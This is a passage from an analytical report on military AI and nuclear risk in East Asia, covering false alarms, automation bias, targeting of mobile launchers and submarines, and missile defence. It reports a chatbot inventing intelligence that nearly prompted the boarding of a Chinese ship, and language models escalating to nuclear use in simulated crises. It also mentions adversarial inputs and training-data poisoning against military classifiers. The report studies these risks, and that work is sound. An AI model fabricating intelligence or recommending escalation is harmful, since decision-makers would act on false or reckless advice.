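The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. In a severe crisis, officials might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The same alarm would then imply about a 91 per cent chance of an attack. If they had overestimated the danger, they would trust a false alarm when a mistake would do the most harm. War also produces more of the events that confuse sensors, such as conventional missile launches and jamming, so the rate of false alarms might rise.

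A system that performs well in peacetime but badly in a war matters for the guarantee because it adds to the risk of fighting for an ally, but not much to the risk of staying out. As the previous section showed, this kind of fault can change a president's decision.

The usual protection against false alarms is a second sensor. If a radar with the same error rates also reported an attack, and its errors were unrelated to the satellite's, the chance of a real attack would rise from 9 to about 99 per cent. But if the same software interpreted both sensors, and half of the satellite's false alarms also fooled the radar, the chance would be only about 16 per cent. An AI system that merges the data into a single picture could hide this problem, because officers would no longer see which evidence was independent.

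People have caught serious false alarms before. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack exercise beyond NORAD headquarters, and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles.

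Petrov was in effect using the base rate. A classifier could do the same calculation, but someone would have to give it a sensible starting estimate, and no database contains the true chance of a nuclear attack in a crisis that has never happened.

### Automation bias, and the opposite problem

Officers in Petrov's position may find it harder to overrule a machine that is usually right. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to trust that classification.

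Soldiers can be reluctant to follow software's advice, contrary to common fears that they trust it too much. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a realistic copy of a military targeting system. It found strong evidence that they were averse to the system's advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, but less so when the system explained its recommendations.

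The study is one of the better pieces of evidence on the question because it tested military personnel with realistic software. Its results are reassuring about false alarms, since a nuclear decision would involve more collateral damage than any other. However, officers who distrust a machine may also ignore a correct warning, and explanations could make things worse if they are persuasive but wrong. The experiments concerned choosing targets, where a soldier can usually decline to strike, but an officer in a warning centre may fear that doing nothing will let an attack destroy the country's missiles.

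*AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also raises the concern that software may produce the answers its operators want. A staff that already expects an attack might then mistake an analysis that supports its fear for independent confirmation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, which only advise.

### How AI could take time away

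An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from Asia to the continental United States. Detecting the missile, assessing the warning and reaching the president take up part of that time, and crews need several minutes to launch after receiving the order. A president who wanted to fire US land-based missiles before they could be destroyed might have ten minutes or less to decide.

But a president does not always face that deadline. The time available ranges from minutes under launch on warning to days or weeks in other cases, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out. The United States can wait for certainty if it accepts the loss of some land-based missiles, because its submarines could retaliate after an attack. In the past, China's government had more time because it planned to absorb a first strike before responding, but it would give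 up some of that time under early warning counterstrike.

If AI cut the assessment from four minutes to two, the president would in principle gain two minutes to think. That time would be lost if commanders demanded an earlier decision, or if an adversary with equally fast systems moved sooner. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* finds that conventional command systems are becoming faster and more connected, but also more vulnerable, with a higher risk of miscalculation in a crisis. A nuclear crisis in Asia would probably grow out of a conventional one, so the speed of these systems matters even if planners leave the nuclear network unchanged.

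### Invented intelligence and the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report contained an error made by AI. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four sources, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a report, which circulated within the military. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*,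 an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites CNN's account that aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the error.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. One of its sources said the report had "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since boarding a merchant ship need not lead to fighting, and the account rests on anonymous sources. In this account, one analyst used a common tool badly, and the result looked enough like ordinary intelligence for armed forces to act on it. None of this required an AI system with authority over weapons.

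The analyst's use of AI to write the report probably made the mistake harder to notice, because readers expect that somebody has checked the sources of a finished intelligence report. The same thing could happen with a report that North Korea was fuelling missiles, or that China had moved warheads out of storage. Such a report would not set off an alarm at NORAD, but it could raise officials' estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 towards 1 in 100, and they would take the next alarm far more seriously.

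Repetition could add to the false confidence. In a hypothetical exercise described in Eurasia Review, one AI assistant summarizes a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. If the label identifying the strike as part of an exercise is lost along the way, an officer sees three consistent reports of an event that never happened.

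An enemy could also cause such errors deliberately. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that attacks disrupting or manipulating military AI could undermine strategic stability by affecting credibility, escalation and trust. North Korea might try to make American software miss a real launch. It would have much less reason to create a false alarm, since that could bring about its own destruction. A third party might have more reason to create a false alarm if it wanted to draw the United States into a war.

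### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The chatbot in the Chinese ship episode supplied a false fact. Researchers have also tested what language models recommend when the facts are given.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The scenarios included a test of an alliance's credibility, a fight over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident,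 and only that player knew it was unintended.

The table shows how often each model reached each level. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent is one occurrence.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
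| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulated crises, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic strike, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). All-out war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario.

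GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which they did 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time.

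These alarming results depend on how the game was built. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes different games, in which models found ways out of the crisis in the first two rounds. They turned to nuclear weapons after the designers gave one side the explicit goal of settling a long-standing dispute on its own terms. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that simple changes to a model's instructions and settings substantially reduced escalation. The high rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is therefore not a fixed property of language models, or an estimate of how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike. Another article in War on the Rocks adds that such games produce data about language models, not about the people who would fight a war.

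The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a more controlled study with the company Scale AI. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model advised and the description of the situation to produce 9,514 prompts. Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged them valid. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

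Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some countries do have more aggressive nuclear doctrines. But a model used to predict North Korea's next step may predict nuclear threats in a situation where it would not predict them from other countries.

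The inconsistency is the more worrying result for anyone who wants advice. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others, although only the order of the options had changed. A staff officer who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

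Neither study tested whether an officer or a president would follow a model's recommendation, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Their scenarios leave out present-day alliances, and the options do not include consulting an ally. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an AI adviser would handle the US guarantee to South Korea or Japan.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from an older CSIS project, reports on crisis games held in early 2023 with human players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The designers varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI, but this had no observable effect on their strategy. Experienced officials may therefore care less about an adversary's AI than the experiments on automated threats suggest. However, the games involved AI throughout a rival's national security system, not a computer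 that would launch nuclear weapons by itself.

### How AI could improve warning

Much of this research focuses on dangers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that fears of accidental escalation have some basis but argues that they cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss. Agahi thinks AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information.

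In the earlier arithmetic, if better software cut false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm meant an attack would rise from 9 to about 50 per cent. False alarms would fall from 1,000 to about 100 in a million occasions, and each one avoided would spare a president a rushed decision. Fewer false alarms would also make it easier for the United States to keep its promise to an ally. AI could also spot preparations for an attack earlier or find an intruder in the command network.

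A very low false-alarm rate is difficult to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 occasions, testers would need about 30,000 trials without one. They could run that many simulations, but the result would hold only if the simulations resembled a real crisis.

Language models may be more useful before a crisis than during one. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes research that uses them to explore American nuclear strategy, including in a conflict with China over Taiwan in 2030. It argues that their main benefit is to help people think differently about escalation and risk. Planners can run such war games many times and discard bad ideas, but a president cannot undo a decision to launch. If the models all have similar tendencies, though, planners could wrongly believe they have considered every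 possibility.

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of nuclear weapons and their warning and command systems for anything that might lead to accidental or unauthorized use. The United States completed one in the early 1990s, and Congress required another in its defence act for 2022. Reviewers could trace which reports share a source and deliberately feed false data into AI tools to see whether staff notice. Eurasia Review recommends similar trials for exercise software. The Chinese ship episode suggests that reviewers should also examine ordinary intelligence tools, even though people don't usually think of them as part of NC3.

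### Missile flight times and the time to consult

Japan and South Korea are much closer to North Korea's missiles than the United States is. The flight time of a short-range missile on an efficient path is roughly √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. By this formula, a missile from Pyongyang would reach Seoul, about 195 kilometres away, in a little over three minutes, and Tokyo, about 1,290 kilometres away, in eight or nine. These are rough estimates, because the formula ignores air resistance and the minute or two in which the engine burns. When North Korea fired a missile over northern Japan in October 2022, the public alert came about five minutes after launch, and the missile crossed the country a minute or two later.

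AI could help most with missile defence and civil warning in the few minutes between a missile's launch and its impact. A nuclear response does not have to be that fast. If North Korea struck Seoul, American submarines would still be intact the next day, and the president would have time to confirm what had happened and talk to any surviving South Korean leaders.

The allies have more to fear from a warning of an attack on the United States itself. If China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan and American sensors indicated that Chinese missiles were heading for silos in the American interior, the president might have ten minutes to decide whether to launch or wait. Japan hosts American bases and could be hit in the next exchange, but its prime minister would probably learn of the decision afterward. Even if AI saved five minutes, that would help Tokyo little unless Japanese officials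 were already on the line and understood the evidence.

Consultation is more realistic in the days before such a warning, when officials are still deciding how dangerous the situation is. Japanese and South Korean intelligence could then expose a mistake in an American report, as a closer review did with the Chinese ship. But it would help only if it came from separate evidence. South Korea receives some of its missile warnings from the American system, so if AI in that system misread a launch, Seoul and Washington might both wrongly report an attack, and each might take the other's report as proof.

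## AI and the search for hidden nuclear forces

A president could wait a day to answer a strike on Seoul only because American submarines would still be hidden in the ocean. China, Russia and North Korea also rely on hiding, and carry many of their missiles on large trucks that can leave their garrisons in a crisis and scatter along roads and into tunnels. If AI makes these missiles easier to find, it changes how much damage the United States would risk by defending an ally and how those countries might behave under pressure.

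### Why states hide their missiles

For most of the Cold War, when few missiles were accurate enough to destroy a hardened silo, states relied heavily on fixed concrete silos to protect their missiles. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. This improvement came mainly from better guidance, and it left states that fear a first strike more dependent on weapons an attacker can't find.

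A mobile launcher can wait in a tunnel, drive at night and fire from almost any flat, firm ground. Jefferson Public Radio (2018) described an underground missile facility at North Korea's Sakkanmol base and quoted an expert who thought a highway would be "an excellent choice" for a launch. North Korea's newer short-range missiles use solid fuel, which lets crews deploy them faster and hide them better, according to CSIS's *Inferring from signaling*.

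Seawater blocks radar and most light, so searchers depend mainly on sound to find submarines, and modern submarines are very quiet. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic to show how hard these vessels are to detect even at close range.

### From detection to a strike

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect it, identify it, keep track of it and hit it before it moves away. AI could help with all four steps, though probably least with the last.

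Satellites do much of the detecting. Ordinary cameras need daylight and clear skies, but synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes, works at night and through cloud. In 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020), commercial radar images showed a North Korean missile submarine under an awning that hid it from cameras. Software can search such images far faster than people. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the United States probably already has more data on launchers than its analysts can process.

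Radar satellites can't see into tunnels, and they can also miss targets in the open. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* notes that one mode of space radar detects only moving objects and another covers only a narrow field. A launcher that stops could disappear from the first mode before anyone has aimed the second at it.

Crews who know when a satellite will pass overhead can move their launchers under cover before it arrives, as New Space Economy explains for the large American KH-11 imaging satellites. More satellites shorten the gaps between passes, and Defense Magazine's *Surviving the First Strike* reports that a new American reconnaissance network had received more than 200 by early 2026. MacDonald (2021) simulated radar constellations for a doctoral thesis and found that tracking launchers would require 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred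 billion dollars. The new network may not carry the necessary radar, so its size doesn't show whether the United States can track launchers.

The attacker must then tell a launcher from everything else on the road. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs for training a classifier. But civilian trucks far outnumber launchers. If a country had 50 launchers and 100,000 heavy civilian trucks, a classifier that mistook one truck in a thousand for a launcher would report 100 false launchers, twice the number of real ones. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) describes enemies who use civilian traffic, towns and woods to hide from American aircraft.

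Combining several kinds of data can remove many of these errors. Launchers usually travel with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle and guards, and their radio messages can reveal where they are, according to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015). A truck of the right size is much more likely to be a launcher if it is travelling in such a convoy on a road that can bear 100 tons. The Pentagon's Maven system already combines drone, satellite, radar and signals data to find targets. The Space Review describes a demonstration in March 2026 in which three mouse clicks turned a detection into a strike plan.

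An enemy can also attack the software. Horowitz and colleagues warned that specially designed data can make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence, and that tampering with its training data can make it learn the wrong thing. A government that parades its launchers controls some of that data, and could fit misleading panels to every launcher on parade and remove them in wartime. Cheaper methods include netting over roads and dummy launchers.

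Tracking is hard because uncertainty about the launcher's position grows quickly. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour. In open country, that is an area of

π × 20² ≈ 1,260 square kilometres

If one nuclear warhead destroyed any launcher within 3 kilometres, it would cover about 28 square kilometres, and the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover the whole circle. After ten minutes the circle would be only 140 square kilometres, and about five warheads might be enough. These figures are illustrative. The real area would often be smaller because heavy launchers can't leave the road everywhere, and a predictive model trained on past movements could shrink it further. Winter-Levy thinks AI could plausibly reduce the area by orders of magnitude.

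But an ICBM also takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so even a target's exact position is out of date by then. Missiles from a nearby submarine would arrive sooner, as would bombs from a drone already overhead, if the drone could survive enemy air defences.

### Why destroying nearly everything is not enough

Suppose the attacker succeeds at each of the four steps 97.4 per cent of the time. The chance of destroying a given launcher is then 0.974 multiplied by itself four times, or about 0.9. If the enemy has 50 launchers and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the results are

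average number of survivors = 50 × (1 − 0.9) = 5

chance that none survives = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

An attack that destroys nine launchers in ten therefore almost never disarms the enemy. The table shows how much better the attacker would have to be and what happens if the enemy builds 50 more launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 50 | Chance that none of 50 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
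|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% | 37% |
| 0.998 | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |

Better AI matters most near the top of this scale. An increase from 0.9 to 0.99 turns an attack that would almost certainly fail into one that would succeed more often than not, which may be why governments worry about improvements that sound small.

The independence assumption is the weak point because the same classifier would examine every image and the same analysts would decide where the tunnels are, so mistakes would tend to occur together. For example, there might be an 80 per cent chance that the attacker's picture of the enemy is sound, in which case it destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. In the other 20 per cent of cases, the enemy has changed its routine or fooled the software, and the probability falls to 0.54. The overall probability is still 0.9, and an average of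 five launchers still survive. But the chance that none survives rises to about 48 per cent, and in the bad case about 23 survive.

Shared errors therefore make both complete success and disaster more likely than the simple calculation implies. Nobody could test the system properly beforehand, because a realistic rehearsal against another country's whole nuclear force might look like the start of a war. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with Winter-Levy, doubts that a president would trust an AI system's output showing where all of China's weapons were.

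### Finding submarines

During the Cold War, the United States was much better at finding Soviet missile submarines than outside analysts believed. Long and Green describe how it used a network of underwater microphones to detect the submarines from hundreds of miles away and guide American attack submarines to their rough location. Early Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, which made them easier to find. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet ones they were following. Later Soviet submarines carried longer-range missiles, so they could stay close to home, protected by Soviet ships and aircraft.

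Cote (2019) observes that the oceans hid American missile submarines much better. Stefanick explains that these submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open water. Chinese and Russian missile submarines operate near their own coasts, in areas including the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, partly because American submarines could detect them farther out.

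A simple search model shows why the size of the ocean matters. Let T be the time searchers need to sweep an area once. If the submarine moves at random, it may slip into water they have already covered, so the chance of having found it by time t is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

The chance of finding any one submarine is 63 per cent after one full sweep and reaches 95 per cent only after three. If 1,000 underwater drones each searched a strip 10 kilometres wide at 10 kilometres an hour, one sweep of 20 million square kilometres would take a little over eight days, and three would take 25. After three sweeps, the chance of having found all of eight submarines would still be only about 66 per cent, and the drones would have to keep following the ones they had found in the meantime.

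False alarms make it harder to find submarines with drones. A drone's sensor may decide a million times an hour whether a faint sound is a submarine. With one false alarm per million decisions, 1,000 drones would report 1,000 nonexistent submarines every hour. If operators make the software less sensitive, it misses real ones. The side being hunted can also cause false alarms by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

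AI is most promising for separating the faint sounds of submarines from background noise. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) assessed quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick also expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, because sensors and drones can more easily protect submarines near home than hunt them across an ocean.

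An article from City St George's, a London university, takes the opposite view, that submarines will no longer move unseen. DW reports that a Chinese team wants to build a self-learning network that scans the ocean in real time. But the network is only a goal, and Sanchez and Stefanick give better reasons for their view. The main reason to be cautious about their view is that experts also thought it impossible to trail Soviet submarines regularly while the US Navy was doing it.

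### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Missile defence has to stop whatever a first strike misses, or whatever an enemy fires first. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the current American defence against ICBMs at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, and their failures were independent, the chance of stopping a warhead would be

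1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96%

At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11. Against 100 warheads, they would stop 24 on average and 76 would get through. Each decoy mistaken for a warhead could waste four interceptors. As with launchers, a single mistake in the software that separates warheads from decoys could make every interceptor miss.

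AI could improve that software and predict a missile's path more quickly. But it would need reliable data on decoys, which the enemy has strong reasons to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy suggests that a rival could stage misleading missile tests for American sensors to record.

Golden Dome, the American programme for a much larger missile defence that includes weapons in space, would add a vast number of sensors and interceptors. *SpaceX Based Eyes for the Kill Chain* (2026), a blog post, says SpaceX won $6.45 billion in Golden Dome contracts in one week in May 2026. The full system would cost far more, and Winter-Levy mentions a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for one that might stop North Korea's ICBMs but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

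A missile defence system with interceptors in orbit would help Japan and South Korea mainly by protecting American cities. It might do little to protect Seoul directly, because a missile fired at it from Pyongyang on an efficient path would rise only about 50 kilometres, probably too low for the interceptors to reach.

### Would a large lead in AI change the outcome?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, not physics, has prevented disarming strikes so far. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. That advantage would shift to the defender if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites to find launchers,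 drones to follow submarines and perhaps 100,000 interceptors in space. Pimpale expects AI to be capable enough by the mid-2030s, and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build these systems.

Pimpale also avoids much of the tracking problem by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in known garrisons when relations are calm, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea.

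Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, notes that sensors are multiplying and that AI is already helping to pick out hidden and moving targets. Sceptics reply that AI may be just as useful for deception, but according to Press, even they accept that governments will feel less sure their weapons are safe.

Some analysts expect hiding to keep its advantage because it is cheap. MacDonald found space radar vulnerable to countermeasures that cost little or already exist, and concluded that the radar was unlikely to upset the nuclear balance. Lalwani and Winter-Levy add that the weaker side can dig tunnels, build dummies or drive its launchers faster instead of matching its rival's AI.

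Cheaper satellites would weaken MacDonald's point about cost, but they still couldn't detect anything through rock. Japan and South Korea would need the US guarantee in a crisis or war, when China would probably have dispersed its launchers already, so Pimpale's surprise attack is the wrong case for judging it. Even if software could design an interceptor in a week, a country would still have to manufacture, launch and test 100,000 of them while its rivals watched.

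The two camps disagree more about the general trend than about particular arsenals. American missile submarines look safe for a long time, while a small country's few land-based launchers look increasingly exposed. China's larger land-based force is somewhere in between. But governments may react to capabilities they expect AI to have soon, well before it has them.

### North Korea: limiting the damage

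AI could help the United States against North Korea even without making a perfect first strike possible. It could help with damage limitation, which means destroying enough of an enemy's weapons to reduce the harm they can do. Suppose North Korea had ten missiles able to reach American cities, American strikes had an 80 per cent chance of destroying each one, and defences stopped half of the rest. On average, one missile would arrive instead of ten, and there would be a 35 per cent chance that none did. The prospect of less damage would make the American promise to Seoul easier to keep. Lieber and Press likewise argue that such capabilities could deter a war and protect allies if one began.

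South Korea might see the same war differently, because most of the missiles that threaten it are short-range and use smaller, more numerous launchers. If the United States destroyed every North Korean ICBM and 45 of 50 short-range launchers, American cities would be safe, but the remaining five launchers could still destroy much of Seoul. The United States may therefore be more willing to strike first than South Korea wants, although South Korea has strike plans of its own.

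The hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 suggests how hard North Korea's short-range launchers would be to find. The American-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Scud launchers and couldn't confirm that it had destroyed a single one. Long and Green consider this a poor guide to hunting nuclear ICBMs, partly because the coalition had not studied Iraq's launch sites beforehand and used conventional weapons against fairly small vehicles that avoided radio. The United States has had decades to study North Korea, but the other differences matter less there because its short-range launchers are also fairly small and Washington would have strong reasons to avoid using nuclear weapons so close to South Korea.

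Better tracking could also push Pyongyang to fire early. If Kim Jong Un believed that American software had found most of his launchers, he might fear losing his whole arsenal if he waited. He might fire at the first sign of an attack, or let local commanders fire if they lost contact with him. This follows from the general theory that vulnerable forces lead to higher alert levels, but there is little direct evidence of what Kim would do. South Korea and Japan would probably be the nearest targets, and they might not immediately know what was coming. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2023 that both had struggled several times to assess North Korean launches as they happened.

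### China: more missiles and a faster launch

China can respond to better tracking in ways that North Korea can't afford. It might simply build more launchers, as the table above shows. Even if an attacker has a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying them all falls from 60 per cent against 50 launchers to 37 per cent against 100 and 13 per cent against 200. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicts arms races for this reason.

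Chinese experts have long studied the danger. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American space radar could follow China's DF-31 launchers continuously, but also concluded that the launchers were not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack. China's recent nuclear build-up is consistent with a fear that its mobile missiles could be tracked. Silos can't be hidden, but having many of them and launching quickly gives China a force that doesn't depend on concealment. The build-up has other plausible causes, though, including American missile defences and China's wider ambitions, and nobody has shown how much of it is due to AI.

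A larger Chinese arsenal would increase the damage the United States could suffer in a nuclear war over Japan, and early warning counterstrike would make such a war more likely to start by mistake. American tracking could therefore make the promise to defend South Korea against the North more believable but the promise to defend Japan against China less believable. Washington can't easily get the first effect without the second, because satellites that look for launchers in North Korea can also pass over China, and Beijing can't be sure what the software does with the pictures.

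### If American submarines became visible

The danger for the allies would be greatest if China or Russia learned to track American missile submarines. The United States would lose its safest nuclear forces and the only ones it now deploys to the Indo-Pacific. It would depend more on bombers and silo-based ICBMs. A president who feared losing the ICBMs would have a stronger reason to launch on warning, and the time to confirm an attack and talk to Tokyo or Seoul would then shrink from a day to a few minutes.

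Submarines that patrol the open ocean remain unlikely to be found, but the risk is greater for those that come closer to Asia. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes anti-submarine exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025 in which Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. The nuclear cruise missiles that the United States plans to put on attack submarines have a shorter range than its submarine-launched ballistic missiles, so the attack submarines might have to operate closer to China's undersea sensors. The cruise missiles are intended partly to reassure Japan and South Korea, but the submarines carrying them could be easier to find than the ballistic missile submarines they would supplement.

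China might be able to damage the allies' confidence without finding the whole fleet. If it detected one American submarine and published the evidence, Japan and South Korea would have to wonder whether it had found the others too, and the United States couldn't prove that they were still hidden without revealing where they were.

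## The allies' own military AI

Japan and South Korea are adding AI to their own forces, and some of it will help them find and attack a nuclear-armed neighbour's missiles. A mistake in Seoul or Tokyo could therefore start a war that the United States has promised to fight. This would reverse the usual fear of entrapment, in which an ally worries that its guarantor will draw it into a war.

### South Korea's sensors and strike plans

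South Korea has practical reasons to want military AI, since it has fewer young people to recruit each year and North Korea keeps building missiles. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) describes software that already analyses surveillance footage for front-line units along the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. The government quadrupled its budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and self-driving vehicles to 142.7 billion won (about $100 million) in 2026. The defence ministry also wants an "AI Staff Officer" model by 2028 and, eventually, 500,000 military drones.

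The AI that matters most for nuclear risk is going into South Korea's three-axis system. The first axis, Kill Chain, is a plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent. AI would identify and track launchers and help attack several at once. The second axis is missile defence, where AI would predict the paths of incoming missiles, assign interceptors and filter out false alarms. The third is massive retaliation with conventional missiles. Seoul named the North Korean leadership as a target when it announced this axis in 2016. AI would manage the target list and assess the damage.

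Kill Chain depends on speed. Suppose, using invented times, that a launcher needs 15 minutes between leaving its tunnel and firing, and a South Korean missile needs four minutes to reach it. That leaves 11 minutes to find the launcher, identify it and get an order from the president. If analysts take ten minutes to find and identify it, the president has one minute to decide, but if software does that work in two minutes, the president has nine. AI could therefore make Kill Chain usable in practice by giving the president enough time to order a strike.

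Software is much less able to determine why a launcher has come out. North Korea itself has fired ballistic missiles only in tests and exercises, so a predictive model has no past attacks to learn from. The model could identify with high confidence a launcher whose crew is preparing to fire, and still have no good basis for telling an attack from another test.

South Korea set up a Strategic Command in October 2024 to bring its most powerful conventional weapons under one headquarters. In *ROK-U.S. CNI and Extended Deterrence Credibility*, Yi (2025) describes its second job as working out with the United States how those weapons would operate alongside American nuclear forces.

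### Who would command in a war

If war broke out today, an American general would command the combined US and South Korean forces. Seoul aims to transfer that role to a South Korean general in 2028, according to Choi, but the date is uncertain. General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, said in December 2026 that the transfer would happen only when the allies had met their agreed conditions. The Korea Times' *Allies train for possible Chinese, Russian intervention in Korean Peninsula conflict* (2026) describes a three-stage process whose second stage tests whether the future headquarters is fully capable.

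The two countries are preparing to use more AI in that headquarters. Their shared command network, in service since 2015, is due to receive software that analyses the battlefield and supports commanders' decisions. Choi reports that South Korea wants the upgrade ready by 2029. If both dates hold, the South Korean commander would take over with the old software and have to replace it within about a year.

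A shared system would help Washington because American officers would see the same recommendations as their South Korean colleagues and would be less likely to learn of a strike only after it happened. But it would also expose both militaries to the same errors and give an enemy a single network to attack. Brunson said that military networks in Pyeongtaek, where the main US base is, were regularly under cyberattack.

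The transfer may make less difference to Kill Chain than to the rest of a war. South Korea already controls its own forces in peacetime, and a strike on missiles before launch would come just as peacetime was ending. An American commander might therefore have no authority over the decision to strike, even with authority over the war that followed.

### Japan's missiles and American software

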